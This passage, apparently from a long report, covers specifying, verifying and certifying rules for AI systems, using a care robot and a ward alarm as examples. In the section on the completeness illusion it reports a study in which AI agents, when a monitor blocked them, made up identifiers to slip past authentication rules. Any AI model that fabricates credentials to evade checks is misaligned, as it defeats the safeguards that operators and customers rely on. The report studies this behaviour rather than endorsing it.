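Now suppose the resident would have to move into a care home if there were no robot, which adds 10 to the resident's gain from every option. The products become 96, 80 and 18, and the solution switches to the first option, the nurse's favourite. The resident still prefers the other two, but now has more to lose if the talks fail. Bargaining therefore favours people who would lose less without an agreement, which is a serious drawback when some of the authors depend on the system. A public body that uses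 bargaining should think carefully about what happens to each person if the talks fail.

### Vetoes for minorities

A veto protects people who would lose every vote, but if everyone has one, hardly anything will pass. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for something in between in *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, part of the ARIA project on combining people's safety preferences. Each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The method then determines which options society can consent to, which may be all of them or none.

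In the basic version, a group's power to block depends on its size. Suppose that s of n people all find an option unacceptable, and that all of them prefer the same share b of the options to it. They can block it if

b > 1 − s/n

Suppose that 20 people consider five sets of rules for the robot, and that five of them find one set unacceptable and prefer all four others. Then b is 4/5 = 0.8, which is more than 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, so the five can block that set. Four people could not block it, because b would have to be more than 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

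In the basic version, an option survives even if 12 of the 20 people find it unacceptable, as long as those 12 can't agree on what would be better. To fix this, Dong and colleagues recommend replacing n with the number of people who accept the option. Twelve opponents then always block an option with eight supporters, because 1 − 12/8 is negative. Four opponents who all rank an option last can also block it, even if the other 16 accept it, because 1 − 4/16 is 0.75.

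Dong and colleagues tested several methods on existing data, including 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, accepting whatever a majority approved let through an option that a minority could have blocked under the basic version. The basic version let through an option without majority approval in 52 cases. The recommended version avoided both problems, as is mathematically guaranteed. But it often kept inferior options when everybody approved another one, so they add a step that compares the options in pairs.

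This work is promising, but it assumes that people report their views truthfully, and none of the data concerned rules for a system that anyone planned to verify. The results also depend on who gets a vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting method that turns stakeholders' preferences into outputs, and does not count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder. The company therefore cannot outvote the public, but it may still decide what people can vote on.

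### Voting on whole sets of rules

The veto method judges each option separately. If the options were single rules, people could consent to both R2 and R3 even if the two conflicted. It is safer to let people choose between whole sets of rules that software has already checked for conflicts. The food charity in Pittsburgh did not face this problem, because its participants' models ranked recipients instead of voting on connected statements.

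The drawback is that there are too many possible sets for anyone to rank them all. Ten disputed rules with two versions each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Somebody has to draw up a shortlist, and might leave out a set that people would have preferred. Letting each group of authors add at least one set of its own would help.

For the care robot, a shortlist might look like this:

| Set of rules | After a refusal, with no fire | If the smoke alarm sounds |
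|---|---|---|
| Short ban | No call for one minute | The robot calls within two minutes, after any ban has ended |
| Fire first | No call for four minutes | The alarm cancels the ban |
| Fire first, lasting refusal | No call unless the resident changes their mind | The alarm cancels the ban |

A resident can compare these without reading any logic, and may well ask why the robot can't phone their daughter instead of an ambulance. The team would then have to go back to the first stage, because phoning a relative is not yet on the list of things the robot can do.

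## Translating the rules into logic and checking that the authors recognise them

A resident can choose between sets of rules written in English, but a verifier needs formulas, so somebody has to translate the chosen set into logic. The resident must then either read the formulas or trust the translator. Many researchers have assumed that people can read the formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic as understandable to people, and none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

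### How well people judge formal rules

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. They used signal temporal logic (the "STL" of the title), which can express rules about measured quantities such as distance. The rules controlled the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant judged 30 cases, deciding whether every route the rules allowed would win. They chose between "valid", "invalid because no route satisfies the rules" and "invalid because blue can lose".

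On average they got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants also usually accepted rules as valid, even when the rules let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. This habit is worrying in someone who approves specifications, because their job is to check for routes that lose.

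Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Apparently the hard part was working out everything a rule allows, which is no easier in English.

People who knew more about formal methods tended to score somewhat higher. But the 13 who knew them well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A buyer should therefore not rely on an expert who has read a formula and feels sure about it.

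A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better when they have to show their work. The 55 participants chose only between "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some had to draw example routes before answering, either three that obeyed the rules and won (for "valid") or one that obeyed the rules and lost (for "invalid"). Part of this group got a warning whenever a route broke the rules.

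Average accuracy was 65 per cent, and the group averages ranged from 62 to 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Drawing the routes, however, roughly doubled the time people took. Among people who got no warnings, 34 per cent of the routes broke the rules they were meant to obey. The tendency to accept bad rules did not show up again, so it may depend on the set-up.

One participant had a better tactic and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this by finding cases where a rule holds but the outcome is bad, and showing them to whoever approves the rule.

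Both studies used an abstract game that participants had just learned, whereas a nurse judging rules for a ward would at least know what can go wrong there.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with temporal logic. They started the project after a talk in which a roboticist explained temporal logic incorrectly and the audience didn't notice. They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew temporal logic. When translating formulas into English, the researchers got 15 per cent wrong and the students about 23 per cent. Writing formulas from English was harder, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong and the students 47 per cent.

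Two of the mistakes matter especially for safety rules:

- **Leaving out "always".** The ward rule □ (low → ◇≤10s alert) applies at every moment. Without the box, it applies only at the moment the system starts.
- **Misreading "until".** In temporal logic, "x until y" means that y must eventually happen. Many people think x may simply go on for ever, including nine of the 11 students in the last round. Others think x has to stop when y begins, which the logic does not require.

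In ordinary English, "until" can mean any of these things, so an author may approve a translation back into English even when the formula uses a meaning of "until" that the author didn't intend.

### What AI translators get right

Estimates of how accurately AI models translate English into formal languages vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck in making AI agents safe. It cites a benchmark on which 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations had the right meaning.

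That benchmark is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Models read a description of a puzzle, such as stacking blocks in a certain order, and wrote its starting position and goal in a formal planning language. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1 per cent of the results had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent described the right puzzle. Planning software could therefore have solved the wrong problem for about 70 per cent of the puzzles. The best model with extra training on the task described the right puzzle 34.2 per cent of the time.

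*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's Codex correctly translated 44.4 per cent of sentences into temporal logic. The paper's tool shows which phrase produced each part of the formula, so a user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. With such corrections, the figure rose to 86.1 per cent.

More recent models did better in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026). The paper tested six models on 15 requirements from existing software documents, and each model translated each requirement five times.

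| Study | Models | Task | Right at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues | Codex | 36 sentences that five experts chose because they seemed hard | 44.4% |
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Puzzles from three toy settings | 24.8% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 requirements from software documents | 63–83% |

The tasks and the marking changed along with the models, so the rows do not measure progress. Zuo and colleagues tested descriptions of a single situation in a planning language, while the other two tested rules about behaviour over time. Cosler and colleagues counted a formula as correct only if it had the meaning the expert had in mind. Newcomb and Ochoa judged each formula by hand and accepted any that fitted the requirement. The 86.1 per cent is the joint result of a model and a person who could tell that the draft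 was wrong, so it does not belong in any of these rows.

All these models are also out of date. Newer models have replaced Codex and GPT-4o, and the companies behind the six models in the last row have since released stronger ones. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as "very low".

The kinds of mistake are more useful to know than the percentages. One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test allows operators to override an automatic mode manually, except under two special conditions. Only 17 per cent of the formulas for it were right. A typical wrong one was:

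□ (automatic ∧ ¬condition 1 ∧ ¬condition 2 → next: override allowed)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula requires the system to allow an override when neither condition applies, but it doesn't forbid one when a condition does apply, so a system that always allowed overrides would satisfy it. Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many of the formulas covered just one of these two parts.

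Such formulas look right, so other AI models may not catch the mistakes either. Tolmach and Klaus describe a study in which an agent produced valid code for 89.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level mathematical statements, but preserved the meaning of only 60.5 per cent. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

### Asking about events instead of formulas

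Authors can check a rule without reading it if someone shows them sequences of events and asks which are acceptable. Suppose a nurse asks for this: "When a patient's oxygen is low, the alarm sounds until a nurse responds." A nurse responds by pressing a button at the bedside. Three possible translations are:

- **A:** low → (alarm U nurse)
- **B:** □ (low → (alarm U nurse))
- **C:** □ (low → ((alarm U nurse) ∨ □ alarm))

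U is the strict "until" of temporal logic, and ∨ means "or". A lacks "always", so it applies only at the first moment. B and C apply at every moment, but B requires a nurse to come eventually, while C allows the alarm to sound for ever if nobody comes.

| What happens | A | B | C | The nurse's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen falls, the alarm sounds, a nurse responds and the alarm stops | Allows | Allows | Allows | Fine |
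| The system starts normally, then oxygen falls and no alarm sounds | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Wrong |
| Oxygen falls and the alarm sounds, but nobody ever comes | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | The alarm did its job |
| Oxygen falls briefly, a nurse responds and the alarm never stops | Allows | Allows | Allows | Wrong |

The second sequence rules out A and the third rules out B. The third also shows that the alarm cannot guarantee that anyone will come, so the hospital has to address that separately, perhaps through a domain assumption or a rule that alerts a second nurse. The fourth sequence shows that even C is incomplete.

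Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have automated this kind of questioning:

1. The software lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. There may be millions.
2. It picks two of them and looks for a sequence that one allows and the other forbids.
3. If there is no such sequence, the two mean the same, and it drops one.
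4. Otherwise it asks the author about the sequence and removes every formula that disagrees with the answer.
5. It repeats this until all the remaining formulas mean the same.

In one example, a robot picks things up and delivers them. One candidate rule requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The software shows the author the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver". When the author rejects it, the software discards the first rule, which allows it.

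Roy and Huang tried the method on 36 target rules, and it found all of them. After ten initial examples, it needed about six more questions on average, or between two and three when the questions covered only sequences that could really happen.

However, a program answered in place of the author in these tests, and it never made a mistake. One wrong answer from a tired nurse would permanently eliminate the right formula, so repeating some questions in a different form would be wise. The method also cannot find a rule about an event missing from the vocabulary.

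No study cited here has tested whether people judge such sequences more accurately than they judge formulas, but there is some reason to hope they do. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside the rules and having people choose between several specifications, because that gives them less opportunity to accept whatever they are shown. A sequence on which two drafts disagree works similarly, since either answer eliminates a draft. A team could also include a few sequences that clearly break a rule everyone has agreed on, to identify authors who are not checking carefully.

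### Explaining a conflict in plain language

To stop the alarm from sounding for ever, the team adds a second rule. The rules are now:

- **Rule 1:** whenever oxygen is below 90 per cent, the alarm sounds until a nurse responds.
- **Rule 2:** when a nurse responds, the alarm stays off until oxygen next drops below 90 per cent.

A solver reports that these rules conflict. It might give the counterexample as a list of variable names and values, but the nurse needs something like this: "Oxygen falls to 86 per cent and the alarm sounds. Two minutes later a nurse responds. A minute after that, oxygen is still only 88 per cent. Rule 1 requires the alarm to start again, and Rule 2 forbids it."

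The team can fix this by making Rule 1 apply when oxygen *drops* below 90 per cent instead of whenever it is below. The rules then never clash, because Rule 1 controls the alarm after a drop and Rule 2 controls it after a response. Greenman and colleagues found the same ambiguity. Some students read "Blue will turn on" as a change from off to on, but the researchers meant only that the light would be on at some point.

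With this fix, however, the alarm stays silent for a patient at 88 per cent if the nurse presses the button and is then called away. The explanation should mention this, because the nurse may prefer an alarm that starts again after five minutes.

The tool SLEEC-LLM produces explanations of this kind for people who write rules for robots. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) tried it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. The groups had up to 25 minutes to repair four faults the researchers had planted in a set of rules.

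| Rules for | Without the language model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ALMI, the home-care robot | 2 of 4 repaired when time ran out | 4 of 4 in 12.5 minutes |
| ASPEN, a forest-monitoring drone | 2 of 4 repaired when time ran out | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes |

Each group did one task with the language model and then the other task without it. With only two groups, the difference between the results with and without the model could come partly from who was in each group, or from tiredness in the second task. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

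The tool also suggests two repairs for each fault, which probably saves a lot of time. Kleijwegt and colleagues measured whether the conflicts disappeared, but not whether the experts would still want the repaired rules a week later. An author in a hurry may take the first suggestion, as the ward team could have done with the silent alarm. The language model might also explain a counterexample wrongly, so the team should keep the original sequence and run it against the rules again.

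VeriPlan, which lets ordinary users check AI-written plans with formal methods, provides further evidence that this sort of feedback helps. Dantas and colleagues report that in a study with 12 users, it improved both the plans and users' satisfaction with them. This supports giving users the results of formal checks, but it doesn't show that they can tell when a rule itself is wrong.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

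A rule that starts with "if" or "when" holds automatically if its condition never occurs. Suppose the ward's sensor reports oxygen as a fraction, such as 0.97, while Rule 1 compares the reading with 90. Then every reading is below 90, so no reading ever *drops* below it. Rule 1 never applies, so a system whose alarm never sounds would pass verification.

AI translators can introduce this fault by accident. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave AI translators false mathematical statements to see whether they would keep the mistake. One was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. One translator added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement applies to nothing, and a proof checker would accept a proof of it.

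To catch rules that are satisfied only because their condition never occurs, a team can ask the solver for a sequence in which the condition occurs and the rule is satisfied. If none exists, something is wrong. If one does, the author should look at it, because it may be absurd for another reason.

The evidence for this check is old but good. In "Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking" (2001), Ilan Beer and colleagues reported that about 20 per cent of rules at IBM held trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rules or the model of the design's surroundings.

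### Breaking the system on purpose

Once the system passes, the team can put faults into it deliberately and run the verifier again. Each fault that matters should break at least one rule. For the ward alarm, with the repaired Rule 1 and a sensor that reports percentages, the results would be:

| Deliberate fault | Rule that fails |
|---|---|
| The alarm never sounds | Rule 1 |
| The alarm stops after a minute although nobody has come | Rule 1 |
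| The alarm continues after a nurse responds | Rule 2 |
| The alarm starts when someone switches on the system, and stops when a nurse responds | None |

The last row shows that a rule is missing. Rule 2 keeps the alarm off only after a nurse has responded, so nothing prevents a false alarm before then. The team can add a rule that the alarm stays off until the first drop.

Yatin Hoskote and colleagues automated a version of this check for hardware in "Coverage Estimation for Symbolic Model Checking" (1999). Their software finds where a signal could have the wrong value without breaking any rule. On real projects it revealed several gaps, one of which led to the discovery of a bug that the original verification had missed. The method hasn't been tested on rules written by nurses or residents, but the last row can be understood without logic, so it is enough to ask the nurse whether a false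 alarm at switch-on would matter.

These checks assume that the verifier analyses the real system. If an AI model has written a simplified version of the program for the verifier, that version may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the program and the simplified version on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This cannot prove that the two match, but it catches some mistakes with little effort.

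### A second translation

For the most important rules, a second team can translate the English into logic without seeing the first team's version. The main reason to do this is that translators differ so much, as the coders of Australia's Copyright Act did.

Formulas should be compared by meaning rather than appearance. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 had the best score at the first attempt, yet only 37 per cent of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement had the same form. In several cases the formulas looked different but meant the same. A solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a sequence that one allows and the other forbids. If it finds one, the author decides whether that sequence should be allowed.

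Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people working independently can make the same mistake. In "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI models seem to have the same problem, since the mistake about manual overrides turned up across the models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested. Two AI translations are therefore a poor substitute for two teams, and it is probably better if at least one team includes someone who knows the setting.

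The teams should also define their own terms. Badly defined terms were the second most common fault in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, with 29 cases. If both ward teams are given a definition of "drop", the solver won't find any difference in what they mean by it. If they each define it from the raw sensor signal, the solver might find that they disagree about a patient whose finger clip falls off, because one team treats the missing reading as zero, which sounds the alarm, and the other ignores it, which leaves the alarm silent. The nurse, who has probably seen many clips fall off, can then say which response the ward needs.

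## Reading and wording the certificate, and revising it after deployment

Suppose a care company buys a home robot. The people who wrote its rules agreed on them and recognised them in the formal version. The buyer, the resident and the resident's daughter probably took no part in this, so they depend on the certificate to find out what the guarantee covers.

### What an outsider needs to know

An outsider can judge a certificate only if it includes at least the following:

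- **The property in plain words.** "The robot calls for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm" is a property, but "the robot is safe" is not. The formula can go in an appendix, with the name of whoever compared the two versions.
- **The exact system.** Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them and not some other one. A version number and a digital fingerprint of the software would help.
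- **Each assumption, and who vouches for it.** To vouch for an assumption is to supply evidence for it and answer for it if it proves false. If nobody will do that, the reader should know.
- **Who supplied, wrote and approved each rule.** *E-LENS* (2025) proposes traceable links between users' ethical requirements and the claims that developers make for a system, so that a reader could follow a resident's request through to a result.
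- **The objections that lost, with the reasons.**
- **What the authors left unspecified.**

Developers may reply that some of this is confidential. Roles can usually replace names, and Ammann mentions cryptographic methods that might one day let outsiders check a proof without seeing sensitive information. But the rules and assumptions have to be public, because nobody can judge a guarantee without knowing what it covers and what it assumes.

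### A sample for the care robot

This shortened sample is for a robot that follows the "fire first" rules, under which a smoke alarm cancels any ban on calling. The people, dates and figures are invented.

| Heading | Sample text |
|---|---|
| System | Robot software 4.2, and no other version. |
| Proved | (1) When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes. (2) When it notices a person on the floor who does not respond or who accepts help, it calls within four minutes. (3) When the person responds and refuses, it does not call for four minutes, unless the smoke alarm sounds. |
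| Assumed | The robot notices a fall within 20 seconds (developer: 400 staged falls by actors under 60). It can tell whether a person is responding (developer: 300 recordings, none of stroke patients). The alarm's signal reaches the robot (installer: tested on site). Emergency support answers within 90 seconds (operator: call records for 2025). |
| Result | If all this holds, emergency support answers within six minutes of a fall, unless the person refuses. |
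| Authors | A fire officer supplied rule 1 and a nurse supplied rule 2. Nine residents chose rule 3 from three options, by six votes to three. The developer's engineer wrote the formulas, and the care company approved them. |
| Overruled | The nurse wanted a refusal to count for only one minute, in case of head injury. The residents preferred four. One resident wanted the robot to phone a relative instead, but it cannot yet make private calls. |
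| Not covered | A person who refuses and then passes out. What the robot does after the four minutes. Injuries that the robot causes. Whether an ambulance arrives in time. |
| Review | Expires on 1 December 2027. Residents, relatives and carers may ask for a review at any time and will get a written answer within 30 days. |

The developer could have described the same proof as "formally verified safe". Someone reading only that phrase would probably expect the robot to get help for anybody who falls and needs it. The sample shows that a call isn't guaranteed for a person who refuses help and then loses consciousness, because the robot asks only once. The resident's daughter could spot this without knowing any formal logic and ask for a rule that makes the robot check again every 30 seconds.

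A developer this open can lose a sale to a competitor that simply advertises "formally verified safe". Buyers and regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to use the same headings. Developers could also hide a serious gap among a dozen trivial ones, so the certificate should begin with the exclusions that could lead to someone's death.

### The false impression of completeness

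Dantas and colleagues warn that a certificate "creates a social expectation of safety" even when the specification leaves out something important. They call this the completeness illusion. They propose presenting a formal certificate as a partial guarantee, limited by how complete the specification is.

A study in their survey shows how much a true statement can mislead. It tested AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, with a monitor checking each action. The monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the legitimate route, agents made up identifiers to get past the authentication rules. A buyer who read "blocks 94 per cent of unsafe actions" would expect much better results. The study used only two models, and nobody has replicated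 the exact figures.

Comparing products would not necessarily have exposed the gap, because no single certificate looks unusual if every developer omits the same thing. Dantas and colleagues looked at seven systems for verifying or controlling agents and found that one partly covered whether an agent's credentials are genuine and the other six did not cover it.

### Specifications and power

Dantas and colleagues also describe the specification as a "power structure", because whoever writes it determines what the system may do. Rules taken from company policies may protect the business at users' expense, and those taken from regulations may lag behind the technology. For example, a care company could have its robot call the company's own paid helpline before an ambulance, and a proof that the robot follows this rule would be just as sound as a proof for a rule that put the user first.

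They propose public libraries of specifications that record each one's authors and versions. An outsider could then see, for example, who removed a protection between versions 2 and 3 of a rule. They would like experts to review the entries, which could include common rules such as requiring human approval before an irreversible action. A mistake that one user finds could also be corrected for everybody.

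This brief proposal is untested and has limits. Publishing a rule shows who wrote it but gives nobody else the power to change it. Sharing rules could also spread them to places where they don't fit. A four-minute delay may be reasonable in a city flat but dangerous on a remote farm, so each entry should include the setting and assumptions its authors wrote it for.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

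Even a complete list of authors and rules does not show who gains from the system and who bears its risks. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for working this out. The template is based on the assurance case, which uses structured argument and evidence to show that a system is acceptable in a particular setting. Britain's offshore industry adopted such cases for safety after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. Porter and colleagues extend them to ethics, and call the use of a system ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

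The template starts with three tables, which list each group's benefits, its remaining risks and the limits on its autonomy. The argument then goes as follows:

1. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk for little benefit must get more benefit or some compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained.
2. The system must not entrench existing inequalities.
3. Specialists and affected people, or representatives they trust, discuss the distribution and adjust the plan until all of them can endorse it.

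If the first step fails and nobody can fix the problem, Porter and colleagues assume that deploying the system would be unacceptable.

The care robot gets residents help more quickly but may miss a fall, and it gives neighbours earlier warning of a fire. A human carer whose visits the company cuts may lose out without gaining anything. A certificate about emergency calls would not mention the carer, but the template would require the company to offer some compensation, such as retraining.

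The word "reasonably" is the template's main weakness. Unreasonable objections do not count against a system, so somebody has to judge which objections are unreasonable. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful participants might dominate, and suggest that everyone imagine not knowing their own position in society. An outsider cannot check whether participants did this, but can check a list of overruled objections. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service, and *Ethics in conversation* (2023) has since applied it to AI voice agents in healthcare.

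### Grading how a developer involved people

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, present a rubric that independent assessors can use to judge how an organisation built and runs an AI system. The assessors interview people in six roles, from leaders to members of affected communities, and examine data, code and documents. They then score the organisation on several topics at each of five stages. One topic at every stage is stakeholder engagement, which they score like this for deployment:

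| Score | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lagging | The team engaged no relevant stakeholders | The team used none of their input |
| 2, basic | It engaged some | It used some |
| 3, intermediate | It engaged most and used most of their useful and valid input | It used most |
| 4, industry-leading | It engaged representatives of every group, each to the planned degree, and all can easily give feedback | It used all |

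A score of 1 on any topic limits the whole system to an overall rating of 2 out of 4, which is below baseline industry expectations, however high its other scores are. A robot with flawless proofs would therefore get a poor rating if its developer had ignored the residents.

The outcome column is less convincing because it rewards a team for using as much input as possible. No team could use both the nurse's one minute and the residents' four, and refusing a bad suggestion would lower the score. An assessor should also look at the reasons for each refusal.

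Kim and colleagues tried the rubric on a private company's tool for tagging documents, which the company had already scrapped, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people involved in these systems and presented the rubric to six experts. The rubric did bring out real problems. One designer admitted that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". But none of the 11 came from the affected communities, and one who worked with people in need of housing doubted that those people would understand the questions. The researchers also did not collect the data and results needed to test the outcome scores, and they describe their evidence as exploratory. For now, the rubric is more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement. Part of the researchers' funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells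 assurance services.

### Does a guarantee only move the problem?

A sceptic may wonder what the proof adds when so much depends on assumptions and rules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk about AI safety, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run correctly, but that guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer.

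*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, concedes that the guarantees are about a model. It replies that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model can include the assumption that emergency support answers within 90 seconds without predicting when it will answer. The paper also argues that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are written down so that people can inspect and dispute them.

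The second reply seems right but incomplete. An unverified robot also has to handle a refusal somehow, perhaps using a number in the code that no resident has ever seen. Writing a specification puts that number where a resident can object to it. But this helps only if outsiders can read the specification and make somebody respond, and experiments have found that people often accept formal rules they should reject.

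It also matters whether the new problem is easier than the one it replaces. The four-minute rule is easier to judge than the robot's whole program. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal that would make DNA synthesis machines prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. The proof would require a model of human biology far beyond current science, so the proposal would replace a hard problem with a harder one.

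### When testing or threat modelling serves better

When a trustworthy model isn't feasible, Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Threat modelling also suits harms that people cannot define precisely, such as a robot that makes a resident feel watched. A nurse, a resident and a security engineer could learn a lot from doing it together for an afternoon.

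Testing is better for abilities that nobody can write down as rules. The care robot needs a neural network to tell whether someone is responding, and "responding" has no exact definition in terms of sound and video. If the network gets each recording wrong with probability p, the chance that it gets all n independent recordings right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and the 300 recordings in the sample certificate, this is about 5 per cent. If the network made no mistakes on them, its true error rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent for people like those in the recordings, but the test provides little evidence about its error rate for stroke patients.

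Property-based testing lies between ordinary tests and proof. A programmer writes a property that should always hold, and software generates random inputs to look for cases where it fails. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool for this that about a million developers use. Property-based testing may be the better choice for a program that changes every week and whose failures are merely annoying. Proof is worth more when the rules are stable and one missed sequence of events could kill someone. Hatfield-Dodds favours mixing methods, and a single certificate can do this by using test results as evidence for a proof's assumptions.

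### Watching the assumptions in use

A proof about the care robot holds only while its assumptions do, so somebody has to keep checking them while the robot is in use. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring a system in use an excellent idea, but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

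| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency support answers within 90 seconds | A longer wait | The robot |
| The alarm's signal reaches the robot | No reaction to a test alarm | A carer |
| The robot notices a fall within 20 seconds | A fall that is missing from the robot's log | The resident or a relative |
| The robot can tell whether a person is responding | A recording that it misjudged | A nurse who reviews recordings |

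Automatic monitoring is not enough, because the robot cannot log a fall it did not detect. Kim and colleagues give their top monitoring score only to teams that also regularly interview users and affected people.

One home provides too little data. If the robot misjudged 5 per cent of the people who fell, there would still be a 36 per cent chance of no mistakes in 20 falls (0.95²⁰). In 100 falls across many homes, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. The care company therefore has to combine reports from all its customers.

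When an assumption fails, the system should switch to more cautious behavior. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a time limit, after which a system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. If the care robot shut down, it could leave a resident on the floor with no way to get help. Its safe mode might be a simple alarm button that connects the resident to a human operator, and the company should install the button before anyone needs it.

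### What should reopen a specification, and who may ask

Two obvious reasons to reopen a specification are a failed assumption and harm that occurs while every rule and assumption holds. A change in circumstances can also be a reason, even when nothing has failed. If the robot gains the ability to phone relatives, the developer's reason for refusing that request no longer applies. If a new resident moves in, the person whose refusals matter most has never approved the rule about refusals.

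It helps to agree in advance on what will trigger a review. In Porter and colleagues' robo-taxi example, the local council publishes data on air quality and re-evaluates the service if the air falls below an agreed standard. Without such a trigger, the organisation that runs a system can go on arguing that things are not yet bad enough to need a review. Even agreed changes can stall. Patient groups complained that this happened with the UK's liver score.

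If only the developer can reopen the specification, the party that would pay for a revision decides whether one is necessary. Ammann asks which institutions could keep such systems open to challenge, but leaves it to future research. One workable arrangement would give anyone affected the right to a written answer by a deadline. A full review would be compulsory after a serious injury, at a regulator's request, or when someone who vouched for an assumption withdraws their support. Residents could also demand a review of how the robot treats their own refusals. Some threshold for other requests is sensible, because constant revision would be expensive and favour organised groups with time to spare.

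A review takes time, so somebody must be able to act before it ends. For the highest score on managing harm, Kim and colleagues require a tested procedure for returning to an earlier version, with a named role for everyone involved.

### What must be proved again

A certificate like the sample rests on two proofs. One shows that the robot obeys its rules, S. The other shows that the rules and the assumptions about the world, W, together imply the requirement, R. A revision may affect either proof, or neither.

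| Change | Does the robot obey S? | Do W and S imply R? |
|---|---|---|
| New software, same rules | Prove again | Still holds |
| A rule added or made stricter | Prove for that rule | Still holds, but check for contradictions |
| A rule removed or relaxed | Still holds | Prove again |
| An assumption removed or weakened | Prove again if the proof used it | Prove again |
| An assumption added or strengthened | Still holds | Still holds, but check for contradictions |
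| A stricter requirement | Still holds | Prove again |

The pattern holds because a conclusion that logically follows from a set of statements still follows when a statement is added, but may not when one is removed. Additions still need to be checked for contradictions, which would make the proof worthless. A new assumption also needs evidence that it is true.

In the sample, the longest delay after a fall is 5 minutes 50 seconds: 20 seconds for the robot to notice, four minutes for it to call and 90 seconds for someone to answer. If monitoring shows that emergency support sometimes takes three minutes to answer, the total becomes 7 minutes 20 seconds, and the six-minute requirement no longer follows. The company could make the robot call within two and a half minutes, which restores the old total but requires a new proof about the robot. It could instead relax the requirement to seven and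 a half minutes, which requires no new software, but the people who would be waiting would have to agree.

Dantas and colleagues recommend dividing a specification by area of concern, so that a team can revise and recheck one part without redoing the rest. The team should still check the whole specification for conflicts like the one between the robot's original rules for fires and falls.

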